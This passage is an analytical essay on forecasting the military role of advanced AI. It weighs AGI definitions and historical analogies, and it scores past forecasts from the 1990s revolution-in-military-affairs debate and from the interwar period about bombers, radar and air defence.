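# Forecasting the military role of transformative AI from historical analogies and capability indicators

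## What is being forecast and why it is hard

Forecasts of the military role of artificial intelligence (AI) estimate what tasks future AI systems will perform in armed forces and how much they will contribute to winning or deterring wars. Many recent forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do most cognitive work at or above human level, with some autonomy. No military has fought with such a system, so forecasters reason from older technologies, from trends in what AI can do and from the judgement of people who have run armed forces.

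Military equipment and AI change at very different speeds. The US Navy plans to buy twelve Columbia-class submarines to carry nuclear missiles. Each has a design life of 42 years, and the class should stay on patrol into the 2080s, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Navy to receive first Columbia-class nuclear submarine in 2028*. (The defence news site 19FortyFive reported that the Navy's budget papers give March 2029 for the first delivery.) GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found in 2026 that major Pentagon weapon programmes now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability. By contrast, four leading AI companies released major new models within 25 days in late 2025, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND.

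The Pentagon is trying to keep up with advances in software. Its strategy memo of January 2026 calls for arrangements with vendors that let the department deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). But its standard framework for assessing such models is not due until June 2027, and it has until January 2028 to assess the major systems it already uses. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a commentary on the annual US defence policy act, points out that developers will release many new models in the meantime.

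Congress nonetheless wants forecasts. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) required the Pentagon to set up a committee of senior officials by 1 April 2026 to analyse the forecast path of AI towards AGI and the likely doctrine of adversaries. The Pentagon must report the findings by 31 January 2027. Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign by 30 June that the committee existed, although the Pentagon is not required to announce it. The section does not define AGI.

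### What counts as AGI

That omission matters because people who write about AGI often have different systems in mind. OpenAI's founding charter describes AGI as systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Sarma and colleagues list this alongside several rival definitions. One requires AGI to match the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. Others require it to set and pursue its own goals, or to automate nearly all of AI research. Transformative AI is a related term for AI whose effect on the economy and society is comparable to that of the industrial revolution, whether or not anyone calls it AGI.

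The choice of milestone can move a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues summarise, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. A submarine delivered in 2029 would be 18 years into its service in 2047 and would have been out of the fleet for 45 years by 2116.

The definition of AGI also changes what the forecast is about. If AGI means doing valuable office work, a military forecast concerns intelligence analysts, logistics planners and staff officers, and humans may still set every goal. If it means pursuing goals independently, the forecast concerns how much command a force will delegate. If it means automating AI research, a small lead might grow quickly, which is the basis for claims about a decisive strategic advantage (a lead large enough for one actor to impose its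 will on all rivals). Two analysts who both forecast "AGI by 2030" can therefore agree on the facts and still disagree about the next war because they define AGI differently. Sarma and colleagues report that in wargames run in 2024, participants' policy recommendations varied dramatically with their definition of AGI and with how much warning they thought they had. Such games are now routine, and RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of simulations of AI-driven disruption for policymakers and others.

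Better definitions of AGI would not settle disagreements about what states would do with it and what would follow. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) collects forecasts from authors who were each free to define AGI. Most defined it as human-level performance or better across a general range of tasks, with a degree of autonomy, but their forecasts differed. Sarah Kreps sees the main danger in a long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives, so a faster and more open race might make war less likely. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger, because rivals cut corners on safety. James Fearon expects AGI to leave the nuclear powers as vulnerable to one another as before.

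On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". His order, which Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* reproduces, gives the new term the existing legal definition of AI, at least until Congress or the president adopts another. Elsewhere "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human ability, whereas a Pentagon paper on "SI" in logistics may describe an ordinary chatbot. In December, Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the change was still causing confusion.

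In December 2026, the strongest public models work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. A year earlier, the evaluation group METR estimated that a leading model could complete tasks of nearly five hours about half the time. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. In November 2026, the Riemann hypothesis was proved with AI. It was one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a short list of famous open questions in mathematics. In a 2025 survey cited by Sarma and colleagues, a quarter of the experts gave AI only a 30 percent chance of solving one of these problems by 2040. Methods for aligning and monitoring these systems remain imperfect.

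### Four separate forecasts

A technology's military role has two parts: the tasks it performs in a force, and the weight it has in winning or deterring wars. Both depend on doctrine, a military's agreed account of how its forces should fight, which it teaches and practises before war. A prediction that "AI will transform warfare" therefore bundles together at least four claims:

- Existence: someone will build a system with a given capability.
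- Use: militaries will give that system particular tasks.
- Adoption: forces will take it up at a certain speed, with the money, training and doctrine it needs.
- Decisiveness: having it will settle wars, or deter them.

Sarma and colleagues similarly distinguish between the first appearance of a capability, its deployment and its effects on society. In military forecasts, use should be a separate stage, because two forces can own the same machine and use it differently. Congress asked the Pentagon's committee about the path of the technology, adversaries' uses of it and its effects on commanders, but not about whether AGI would win a war.

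The US Army's augmented-reality headset shows that some of these claims can be true while others are false. Companies were already selling such headsets in 2018, when the Army began a programme to give soldiers one for close combat. A forecast that the technology would exist was therefore right, but a forecast that infantry would be fighting with it by the early 2020s was wrong about both use and adoption. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) lists the programme among those that have yet to deliver, and Legis1, summarising GAO's findings, counts three acquisition efforts in eight years. The headset has not decided a battle either. One could fairly object that a headset fit for an office is not the capability that infantry need, in which case the existence forecast failed too. This is a good reason to specify a capability before putting a date on it.

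Since each claim depends on the ones before it, the uncertainty multiplies. Write E, U, A and D for existence, use, adoption and decisiveness. For any one use of AI:

P(all four) = P(E) × P(U given E) × P(A given E and U) × P(D given E, U and A)

Someone who puts these at 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 gets a combined probability of about 0.09, despite being nearly sure that the capability will arrive. The figures are invented, and the method can also produce estimates that are too low. AI has many possible uses, each with its own chain, so the chance that at least one proves decisive is higher than the chance for any single one. Sarma and colleagues also note that a sufficiently capable system might help with its own deployment, which would make past rates of adoption a poor guide to the third number.

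How quickly a force adopts a technology also depends on the technology. In September 2026 the Pentagon's digital chief, Cameron Stanley, said that up to 2 million people a week were using GenAI.mil, the department's platform for frontier AI models. Before its launch, perhaps 80,000 people in the department had used AI at all, he said in remarks covered by MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. That is very fast compared with a 12-year weapon programme. But people can use a chat tool without any change in doctrine, so the number of weekly users is weak evidence that units plan or fight differently.

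### What national security leaders told OpenAI

Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) discussed the problem of prediction with senior figures from US national security, science and economics for *AI and International Security*, a paper OpenAI published in February. The authors thank 18 people for speaking with them, including the former national security adviser H. R. McMaster and Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. Nobody they spoke with expressed confidence that they could predict how AI will affect international security, or that they knew the best course of action. Shanahan described decision-makers torn between claims that AI will end the human race and claims that it cannot add four-digit numbers.

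Interviewees often named adoption as the deciding factor. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, said that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on how well the military assimilates it. He compared the current situation to a feast set before someone whose "jaw is wired shut".

OpenAI sells AI systems, and one of the 18 interviewees is its own chief economist, so it has reason to favour the conclusion that the technology is ready and the customer is slow. The paper includes neither the interview questions nor any counts, so "often" could mean five people or fifteen. Some interviewees had also held that conclusion for years. Michael Horowitz, for instance, coined the term adoption capacity for the money and organisational flexibility that a military needs to take up an innovation. Still, GAO has nothing to sell, and its delivery times support the same conclusion. The admission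 that nobody can predict the outcome is harder to attribute to a sales motive, though it supports the paper's case that governments need better information from AI laboratories.

Pruet and colleagues write that much of the disagreement over timing is now between two years and ten, and that both are short by the standards of security institutions. This seems right for submarines, but the eight-year difference is a very long time for software that the Pentagon hopes to replace within 30 days of each new release.

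### Arguing from older technologies

With no war fought by AGI to study, many forecasters turn to historical analogy: the inference that a new technology will behave like an older one because the two share relevant features. Written out, the argument runs:

1. The old case had feature F and outcome O.
2. In the old case, F caused O.
3. The new case has F.
4. So the new case will probably have O.

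Pruet and colleagues compare AI to the marine chronometer, a clock accurate enough to fix a ship's longitude. Its inventors had commercial navigation in mind, but it transformed naval warfare. They argue, roughly, that AI is also a general-purpose technology with mostly civilian backers, so its largest effects on security will probably be indirect too. The weak point is the assumption that the chronometer's civilian origin explains its military effect. Plenty of civilian inventions never changed a war, so civilian origin cannot explain the effect by itself. A better candidate is that the chronometer removed one particular limit on navies that already had ocean-going ships and guns. If so, a forecaster should ask which limit AI removes, and which militaries already have everything else they need.

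Authors sometimes pick an analogy to fit their conclusion. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) is unusually open about this. It relies mainly on nuclear arms control, states a preference for "clarity and actionability" over precision, and sets other precedents aside because several frameworks would fragment its argument. One reason it gives is that the nuclear record is the longest one of hostile superpowers building trust through verification, which is a good reason to study that record. It also says that the dangers are comparable, but this assumes a good part of what a forecast is supposed to find out. The choice of analogy may be fine for advocacy, but it adds no evidence that AI will behave like nuclear weapons.

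People also remember technologies that succeeded more readily than those that failed. Besides the chronometer, Pruet and colleagues cite the telegraph, the steamship, quinine and the stirrup, all as successes, though historians have disputed the stirrup's effect on medieval society since the 1960s. If twenty technologies had feature F and four of them changed the balance of power, a list of only those four would suggest that technologies with F always do so, when the true rate is one in five. The Army's headset would belong on the full list, but few people writing about military history in broad terms would think to include it.

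An analogy can also fail because the new case has a feature that the old one lacked. US factories took two to four decades to gain much from electricity. Sarma and colleagues treat that as a real precedent for slow adoption, but they warn that software spreads through the cloud almost at once. AI could also help its adopters reorganize their work, which electric motors could not do for factory owners. Premises 1 to 3 can all be true while a new feature blocks the outcome or speeds it up, so a forecaster who checks only the shared features will miss it.

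Capability indicators offer a partial check. A capability indicator is an observable measure whose value should change the probability given to a forecast. Sarma and colleagues suggest two: AI systems completing multi-week software projects on their own, and AI automating more than half of AI research. Either would be a reason to revise forecasts that put AGI far off. How far to revise depends on a ratio:

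new odds = old odds × P(indicator if the forecast is true) / P(indicator if it is false)

If an observer thinks the multi-week result is three times as likely in a world where AGI arrives by 2030 as in one where it does not, seeing it should triple the odds on 2030. The same result might barely move the odds that AI will decide a war, since the observer would expect to see it whether or not AI does. Forecasters may be tempted to substitute the plentiful evidence about whether AGI will exist for the scarce evidence about whether militaries will adopt it and whether it will be decisive. Sarma and colleagues also find that the field has no resolved AGI forecasts to calibrate judgement against. The nearest thing to a track record is the set of older predictions about war that have resolved.

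## How forecasts from the 1990s about warfare in 2020 turned out

In the 1990s, American defence experts argued about whether a revolution in military affairs (RMA) had begun. An RMA is a combined change in technology, organisation and operations that makes older ways of fighting obsolete. Some of them made specific predictions about 2020, and researchers have since checked them. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, asked US Army scientists to judge 81 predictions. O'Hanlon (2018), in *A Retrospective on the So-Called Revolution in Military Affairs, 2000-2020*, graded the forecasts in his own 2000 book. The forecasts scored well in both reviews, but mostly for predicting what engineers would be able to build, which is easier than predicting what armed forces would do with it.

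### The argument over a military revolution

The idea came from the Soviet Union. In the 1980s, Soviet theorists worried about American "reconnaissance-strike" systems, which link sensors to precision weapons, because Soviet plans for a war in Europe relied on superior numbers and successive waves of troops. Andrew Marshall, who ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, adapted the idea to study how technology changes war. Owen Daniels tells this history in an essay for CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, and lists four components of an RMA:

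- Technological change: new technical abilities appear.
- Military systems evolution: forces build them into weapons and other equipment.
- Operational innovation: commanders find new ways to fight with that equipment.
- Organisational adaptation: forces change their structure to suit the new way of fighting.

Marshall stressed that technology only makes a military revolution possible, and that the revolution itself requires new concepts of operation and often new organisations. Many people overlooked this after precision-guided weapons did great damage to Iraq's army in the 1991 Gulf War. According to Daniels's CSET essay, they mistook reconnaissance-strike for the only revolution in military affairs and came to expect wars with little confusion or friction.

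Advances in computing encouraged RMA advocates. O'Hanlon recalls that they often cited Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. They tended to argue that other military technologies were beginning to improve at a similar pace. The National Defense Panel, an official review of 1997, took this view of fields as different as bioengineering, rocketry and ground vehicles. If the panel was right, the United States had good reason to do as some advocates wanted and cut overseas deployments, peacekeeping and combat units to pay for research and experiments.

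Progress in chips is weak evidence of progress in engines or armour. The number of transistors on a chip rose about a hundredfold, from about 10 million in 2000 to more than a billion by 2015. Over roughly the same period, car engines gained about a third in power for their size, and the cost of putting a pound into orbit barely changed. Kott (2019), in *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past*, measured seven centuries of direct-fire weapons, from bows to tanks, by the kinetic energy they can aim at a target per unit of time and weight. Since the 1830s, this measure has doubled about every 15 years. Over 20 years, that rate multiplies performance by about 2.5, while doubling every two years multiplies it by about 1,000.

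Confusing the two rates was expensive. In 2009 the Pentagon cancelled the Army's Future Combat Systems programme, which was meant to produce a family of light, networked vehicles. Kott thinks planners in the 1990s should have foreseen that the technology was decades away.

### How the Army's scientists scored 81 predictions

When they published their study, Kott was chief scientist of the US Army Research Laboratory and Perconti was its director. They searched works from 1990 to 2000 for specific technical predictions about 2020 and chose five sources: a news magazine article, a think-tank report, O'Hanlon's book, the findings of an Army study group and a thriller by Ralph Peters, an Army intelligence officer. They left out purely naval and air technologies, weapons of mass destruction and anything too vague to check, such as a "growing role of information". After merging similar predictions,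 they had 81 statements. One was that swarms of armed drones would be able to destroy many ground targets. Another was that front-line troops would use palm-sized drones to see several hundred yards ahead, a use familiar from the war in Ukraine since 2022.

Ten senior civilian Army scientists, each with a doctorate and 20 to 30 years of experience, judged the statements. They worked independently and could skip statements outside their expertise, so each statement received between 4 and 10 assessments, for a total of 637. They scored each statement from 0 ("not true at all") to 1 ("entirely true"). Where the experts disagreed, Kott and Perconti adopted the prevailing view rather than averaging the scores, and gave extra weight to those who knew the field best.

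Kott and Perconti counted a statement as entirely true if the technology it described had reached technology readiness level 8 in any technologically developed country by 2020. The scale measures maturity from 1 to 9. A complete system reaches level 8 when it has passed its tests and level 9 when it has also worked in real missions. They chose level 8 because they wanted to judge the technology alone, and missions depend on politics and on whether a war breaks out. They also accepted a system if a company was selling it or a military force was using it, even experimentally.

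The mean accuracy was 0.76. It was 0.87 for the 38 statements about information technologies (sensing, cyber and electronic warfare, and command and control) and 0.65 for the 43 about physical technologies (weapons, protection and vehicles). Predictions about sensing were the most accurate, at 0.95, and those about weapons that fire at targets in direct view were the least, at 0.50. A gap this large between the two groups would be unlikely by chance, with a p-value of 0.0044 if half-true statements count as successes and 0.035 if they do not. But the test treats the statements as independent, and several describe much the same network of drones and sensors, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than these p-values suggest.

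An older paper, Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), reports a similar result. A panel judged 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, in a 1967 book, had called very likely by 2000. The panel rated fewer than half of them good and timely, but about 80 percent of those in computing and communications. Albright suggests that forecasters in 1967 could already see steady trends in the cost and capability of computers.

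### Why another study found 14 percent

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, also checked old forecasts and found much lower success rates. Forecasts for up to ten years ahead succeeded 38 or 39 percent of the time, and longer-range forecasts succeeded only 14 percent of the time.

Much of the difference comes from how the studies scored forecasts. Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as a success only if the event happened within 30 percent of the forecast's time horizon on either side of the predicted year. A prediction made in 1996 about 2020 has a horizon of 24 years, so the event would have to happen between about 2013 and 2027. Kott and Perconti accepted any date up to 2020. If the prediction was about a drone that was ready in 2005, it would succeed under Kott and Perconti's rule but fail under Fye and colleagues'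 because the drone arrived too early.

Timing cannot explain the whole gap between 14 percent and 76 percent. Fye and colleagues found that forecasters were as likely to expect an event too late as too early. If the same is true of long-range forecasts, then even if every predicted event eventually happened, only about half would have happened by the predicted date, which is well short of 76 percent. The rest of the gap probably comes from different criteria for success. According to Kott and Perconti, the earlier study checked whether a technology had reached the predicted rate of adoption, whereas they required only one fully tested system in one country. The 14 percent is therefore closer to a measure of how often technologies were adopted on schedule, while the 76 percent measures how often they existed at all by the deadline.

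### What the 76 percent leaves out

One of the 81 statements was that a tank, gun or mortar would operate unmanned. Kott and Perconti print eight scores for it, and six are full marks, although human crews still drove the world's tank fleets in 2018. Most of the predictions about microwave and other radio-frequency weapons fell under cyber and electronic warfare, where the mean score was 0.94, so hardly any predictions in that category can have failed. Yet O'Hanlon wrote in 2018 that microwave weapons had progressed in the laboratory but could do very little in the field, and he marked down his own forecast for radio-frequency weapons. Both judgements can be right, because a device can pass its tests without being much use to a soldier. The scores also don't measure performance. Kott points out that a prediction that some tank munitions will be laser-guided doesn't specify their range or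 how much armour they can penetrate.

Some predictions were very easy. One was that armies would use computers widely on the battlefield. Another was that satellites and aircraft such as JSTARS, a radar plane, would track enemy forces. JSTARS had already done so in the 1991 Gulf War.

Kott and Perconti did not count important technologies that nobody predicted, and they consider this perhaps the most serious limitation of their study. If 62 of the 81 predictions came true and forecasters missed another 60 technologies of similar importance, their accuracy would still be about 0.76, but they would have foreseen only about half of what arrived. The 60 is invented, since nobody has done the count. O'Hanlon mentions some real candidates that are not among the 81 statements, including encrypted messaging for terrorists, recruitment through social media, and cheap navigation aids that help insurgents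 improvise precision strikes.

The study also dropped the forecasters' caveats. If someone wrote that a technology might be available if research went well, Kott and Perconti recorded this as a statement that it would be. This penalizes careful forecasters and makes it impossible to check their calibration, meaning whether the things they thought 70 percent likely happened about 70 percent of the time. The list also includes forecasts from different sources that sometimes contradict one another. Peters predicted an aircraft with an electromagnetic gun, while O'Hanlon wrote that such guns would not be available on ground or air platforms. One of these forecasts was nearly certain to score well, even if neither forecaster knew much about electromagnetic guns.

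All ten judges worked for the Army, which had spent two decades developing many of these technologies and had some interest in seeing them as successes. An outside panel would have been more convincing. Some evidence against bias is that the judges gave their lowest marks to direct-fire weapons, which matter a great deal to an army. The same paper also uses a looser measure that is harder to defend. Kott and Perconti report that 72 of the 81 statements (89 percent) pointed to research areas that had advanced significantly and were still active. The National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) makes a case for judging forecasts by more than their accuracy, but an army can help a prediction pass this particular test by continuing to fund the research.

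### O'Hanlon's marks for his own forecasts

O'Hanlon's book was the largest source for the Army study and contributed to 33 of its statements, so his review is not independent confirmation. His review still adds information because he had also said which technologies would change little. He considered the physical limits on each of 29 technologies, read the research literature and consulted experts, including some at weapons laboratories, then forecast whether each technology's progress by 2020 would be moderate, high or revolutionary.

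The categories are loose. As O'Hanlon explains them, moderate progress means an improvement of up to a couple of tens of percent, and high progress means perhaps 50 to 100 percent. Revolutionary progress lets forces accomplish important tasks that they could not even attempt before. His revisions in 2018 were as follows:

| Forecast in 2000 | Technologies | Unchanged in 2018 | Raised | Lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
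| Moderate | 19 | 17 | 2 | 0 |
| High | 8 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| Revolutionary | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

O'Hanlon gave himself an A-minus, "at the risk of provoking hecklers". Of his 29 ratings, 19 stood, and 17 of those were forecasts of moderate progress. Every forecast of high progress (the middle row) was wrong. On his revised ratings, 24 technologies made moderate progress, two made high progress and three were revolutionary. Forecasting moderate progress for all 29 would therefore have been right 24 times, five more than he was.

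By this count, most of O'Hanlon's success came from predicting little change. But that was a bold prediction in 2000, when RMA advocates expected rapid progress almost everywhere and wanted budgets to match. Someone who predicted "moderate" change for every technology would have missed computer hardware, computer software and robotics, the three that changed most. O'Hanlon got both computing categories right, although that took no great foresight because Moore's law was already 35 years old.

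His eight "high" ratings are more worrying, because they covered technologies that looked promising in the laboratory but were unproven in the field. Seven of these technologies progressed more slowly than he expected: chemical and biological sensors, radio and laser communications, and radio-frequency, non-lethal and biological weapons. Most biological and chemical detectors, for instance, still tested for one agent at a time and were often slow and unwieldy.

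O'Hanlon credits his method rather than any special insight. Major weapons often take 20 years to develop, so forecasters can see much of the future in what laboratories and armed services are working on now. The F-35 fighter, the Virginia-class submarine and the Ford-class aircraft carrier were all in research or development by 2000. These long development times are a good reason to trust long-range forecasts about ships and aircraft, but they give much less support to forecasts about software that a force hopes to replace within a month of each new release.

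### The two misses

O'Hanlon admits to two main errors. The first was in robotics, where he had expected high but not revolutionary progress. By 2018 the Pentagon owned about 20,000 unmanned vehicles. Small, cheap processors had made drones far more capable, and the wars after the attacks of 11 September 2001 gave American forces urgent uses for them, such as hunting for members of al-Qaida. O'Hanlon had examined technologies one at a time and so underestimated what they could do together.

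O'Hanlon's other error was that he predicted the progress of computers but not how vulnerable they would make the forces that relied on them. Militaries put computers into almost everything and for years gave little thought to how an enemy might exploit them. In 2017 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found almost no major US weapon system whose cyber systems it could confidently vouch for. A retired Army logistician told O'Hanlon that the Army often did not know where its supplies were in the 1991 Gulf War and tracked them much better in Iraq in 2003, but might do much worse in future because of cyberattacks.

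Other forecasters had predicted part of this. Peters and the think-tank analyst Michael Vickers both predicted computer viruses that could destroy distant machines, and the Army's judges gave predictions about cyber and electronic warfare very high marks. So forecasters in the 1990s could foresee such weapons, but it was harder to foresee how careless their own side would be.

O'Hanlon concludes that the hardest things to predict are combinations of technologies and how military organisations respond to them. His two misses support this, and they also show that these organisations do not always resist new technology or respond to it slowly. American forces adopted drones energetically because a war made the need obvious. They also adopted computers quickly but were slow to protect them.

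Neither review assessed whether the predicted technologies would decide wars. Kott and Perconti excluded predictions about how armies would fight, although they found many of them prescient. The RMA's main wartime trial since 1991, the Iraq war, had mixed results. O'Hanlon recalls in Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war* that the Bush administration hoped precision weapons would make the 2003 invasion easy. American forces overthrew Saddam Hussein quickly but then faced years of insurgency. Precision weapons worked much as forecasters had expected, but no sensor could reliably find enemy infantry at a distance, and fighters with rifles and homemade bombs remained dangerous.

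### The forecast for 2020 to 2040

O'Hanlon repeated the exercise in 2018 in *Forecasting Change in Military Technology, 2020-2040* and was less sceptical. He thought computers, robotics and AI might drive a true military revolution. He also added ten categories to the 29 on his 2000 list, including "artificial intelligence and big data".

He rated the odds of major breakthroughs as high, but he had fairly narrow AI in mind. He described systems that learn by trial and error to pick out missiles in photographs or people in crowds, combine data from many satellites and guide swarms of robots. In Brookings' *The role of AI in future warfare*, he imagined Russia blocking the sea approach to Riga with self-propelled mines that communicate and reposition themselves. The approach is about 40 miles wide, so a line with one mine per mile would need 40 mines. Several such lines would need 200 to 500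 mines and cost no more than several hundred million dollars. At the time, a RAND study rated such networks at readiness levels 1 to 3. In this scenario he thought through how several technologies might work together, which he had failed to do in his first forecast. He concluded that robotics and AI could play a "central" role in warfare by 2040.

Six years into the forecast period, his forecast looks broadly right in direction but less accurate in detail. He did not anticipate that the strongest AI models would be general-purpose agents. He expected AI to matter mainly in sensors and weapons, but the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform has brought it to far more people at their desks. He also thought that Russia or China might soon lead in AI. The strongest public models now come from three American companies, and the best Chinese open-weight models are some months behind.

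O'Hanlon (2022) revisited these views in *Military Innovation and Technological Change* but left the passage on AI almost unchanged, ten months before ChatGPT appeared. In 2016 General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that the United States could be about a decade away from being able to build a robot that decides on its own when to shoot and whom to kill. In 2022 O'Hanlon judged that this ability was still close to a decade away. Nobody had specified what would count as such a robot, and some of the predictions from the 1990s, such as a gun that automatically finds a target and fires, come close to describing one.

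It is too early to call the forecast a failure, since it runs to 2040. But O'Hanlon's method is to look at what laboratories are doing now, and although he looked at the right field, he did not see which part of it would matter most. The design behind today's language models was already public in 2017, a year before he wrote.

### AI measured against the four components

Daniels's CSET essay, online by November 2024, applies the revolution in military affairs (RMA) framework to AI in the United States and China. He found that the technology was advancing quickly but unevenly, and that many systems were unreliable outside the conditions they were trained for. Both countries were adding AI to drones, logistics, cyber operations and decision support, but progress was "broader than it is deep". He saw little operational innovation, and neither country had reorganised its forces because of AI.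 He therefore thought AI unlikely to reshape military affairs in the near term. *The "AI RMA"*, a longer paper by Daniels, concludes that AI may be more likely to complete the reconnaissance-strike revolution than to start a new one.

Two years later, Daniels's assessment of the technology is out of date because general models can now do far more than the systems he described. The rest of his analysis has held up better. He suggested several signs that a revolution was becoming more likely, including reliable ways to test military AI and new doctrine that incorporates it. The Pentagon has yet to finish its standard framework for assessing AI models. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) uses autonomous drones as a case study and identifies eight bottlenecks that keep the Pentagon from transforming as rapidly as it wants.

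Sceptics of an AI revolution can also point to the 1990s, when O'Hanlon was largely right to resist claims of a revolution in warfare. A commentary in War on the Rocks (2025) describes a familiar cycle in which pundits warn that America is falling behind, officials call for new doctrine and the defence establishment persuades itself that a revolution has begun. But O'Hanlon's two worst errors were about how armed forces would respond to new technology, and the case against an AI revolution now rests on the same kind of forecast, that they will be slow to change how they fight. Much of the evidence about when forces do change comes from the years between the world wars, when several countries had tanks, bombers and aircraft carriers but used them very differently.

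## Bombers, tanks and aircraft carriers between the world wars

By the end of the First World War in November 1918, bombers, tanks and aircraft carriers had all seen combat. German bombers had raided London, and Allied tanks had helped break the trench lines in France. In July 1918, seven fighters from the carrier HMS Furious had destroyed two airships in their sheds at Tondern, then in northern Germany. A forecaster in 1918 could safely predict that these weapons would exist in 1939, but their military role was much less clear. Most governments were still wrong about the role of at least one of them when the next war began. In general, they expected too much from bombing civilians and too little from tanks and carriers used in large groups.

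### Why forecasters expected bombers to win wars quickly

The best-known forecast came from an Italian general. Douhet (1921), in *The Command of the Air*, argued that an air force could win a war almost on its own. He relied on three premises:

- No defence against bombers works. The attacker chooses the target, so a defender with twenty places to protect needs a full-strength force at each, or twenty times as many aircraft as the attacker. Fighters cannot stay in the air all day, and those on the ground can seldom take off in time.
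- Bombs need not be accurate, because the targets that matter are large. Douhet calculated that ten aircraft carrying two tons of bombs each could destroy everything in a circle 500 metres across. A force with 50 such units could destroy 50 targets in a single flight.
- Civilians will give in. After a few days of explosives, fire and poison gas, they would demand peace, perhaps before their army and navy had finished mobilising.

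If all this was true, a country that bought fighters and anti-aircraft guns was wasting its money, and its only real protection was to destroy the enemy's aircraft on the ground first. Douhet's account of air defence was fair for its time, since he had watched Italian guns and fighters fail to protect Venice and Treviso. He had much less evidence that civilians would panic easily. His example was a funeral for raid victims in Brescia, where a mourner mistook a bird for an enemy plane.

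### The British casualty estimates

British officials had similar fears. *The Expected Consequences*, a chapter of Britain's official history of the war, traces their casualty estimates to 1924, when the Air Staff assumed from the few raids of 1917–18 that each ton of bombs would kill or injure 50 people. As estimates of German bombing capacity rose in the 1930s, officials kept multiplying the tonnage by 50. By 1937 most senior civil servants who used the multiplier no longer knew where it came from. The department in charge of air-raid precautions later raised it to 72, after reports that 42 tons of bombs had caused 3,000 casualties in Barcelona in March 1938.

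In 1937 the Committee of Imperial Defence assumed that a 60-day attack might kill 600,000 people and injure 1.2 million. The Ministry of Health estimated that it might need between 1 million and 2.8 million hospital beds, and in April 1939 it sent local authorities a million burial forms. London's police commissioner wanted 17,000 soldiers to control the crowds leaving the city. A committee of eminent psychiatrists suggested that mental casualties might outnumber physical ones by three to one.

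*Arithmetic of Stress*, a later chapter of the same history, compares the forecasts with what happened:

| | Forecast before the war | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Civilians killed | 600,000 in 60 days | About 60,000 in the whole war |
| Civilians injured | 1,200,000 in 60 days | About 235,000 in the whole war |
| Casualties per ton of bombs | 50 to 72 | 15 to 20 in large cities |
| Bombs on London | Nearly 10,000 tons in two weeks | Less than that from piloted aircraft in the whole war |
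| Houses destroyed | At least 500,000 in a year | 222,000 in the whole war |

The forecast was further off on casualties per ton than on the total weight of bombs. At 50 casualties per ton, its 1.8 million casualties imply about 36,000 tons. Germany dropped roughly twice that on the United Kingdom, though over five years rather than 60 days, and caused about a sixth of the predicted casualties. Even in large cities, the number of casualties per ton was about a third of the forecast.

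The forecasters were partly right, because their warnings helped to prevent the deaths they predicted. Fear of bombing led the government to evacuate children and provide shelters, and the official history lists these measures among the reasons for the lower toll. This effect makes the forecasts hard to score. But the official history describes the gap between the predicted and actual deaths as too wide to explain on technical grounds alone, and also attributes it to a lack of research and uncritical use of old evidence.

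Officials planned for mass graves but gave little thought to survivors who would lose their homes. For every civilian killed, bombs drove about 35 others out of their homes. By June 1941 about 2.25 million people had been homeless at some point, and the size of the problem surprised the authorities. Per ton, bombs killed far fewer people than planners had expected but damaged more housing.

### How radar changed air defence

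Douhet's case against fighters assumed that they would not know when or where bombers would arrive. Britain began to solve this problem in the mid-1930s, after rumours of a German death ray led the Air Ministry to consult the physicist Robert Watson-Watt, who turned to radar instead. The coastal Chain Home stations could detect aircraft up to 200 miles away, according to the RAF Museum's *RADAR*, so fighters no longer had to patrol continuously.

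This also undermined Douhet's arithmetic, because a commander with enough warning can send the same squadrons to whichever of twenty places the enemy is approaching and does not need twenty separate forces. Wood's *The Dowding System* describes how Fighter Command set out from 1936 to build a defence that would stop daylight raids or inflict losses too heavy for them to continue. The equipment alone was not enough, because radar operators, ground observers and control rooms had to work as one system. The radar chain faced out to sea, so the Observer Corps had to track bombers by eye once they crossed the coast. The defence was weak at night until fighters carried radar, and the first success with the new airborne set came only in November 1940.

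The advantage shifted between attacking bombers and defending fighters more than once. American commanders believed that heavily armed bombers in formation could protect themselves. On 14 October 1943 they sent 228 bombers beyond the range of their escorts to attack ball-bearing plants at Schweinfurt, lost 62, and then suspended such raids. A few months later, long-range Mustang fighters arrived in numbers, and by spring 1944 the German air force could no longer mount an effective defence. A forecast of the offence-defence balance (the resources and lives needed to attack compared with those needed to defend) that was accurate in October 1943 could therefore have been wrong six months later.

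### What bombing did to Germany

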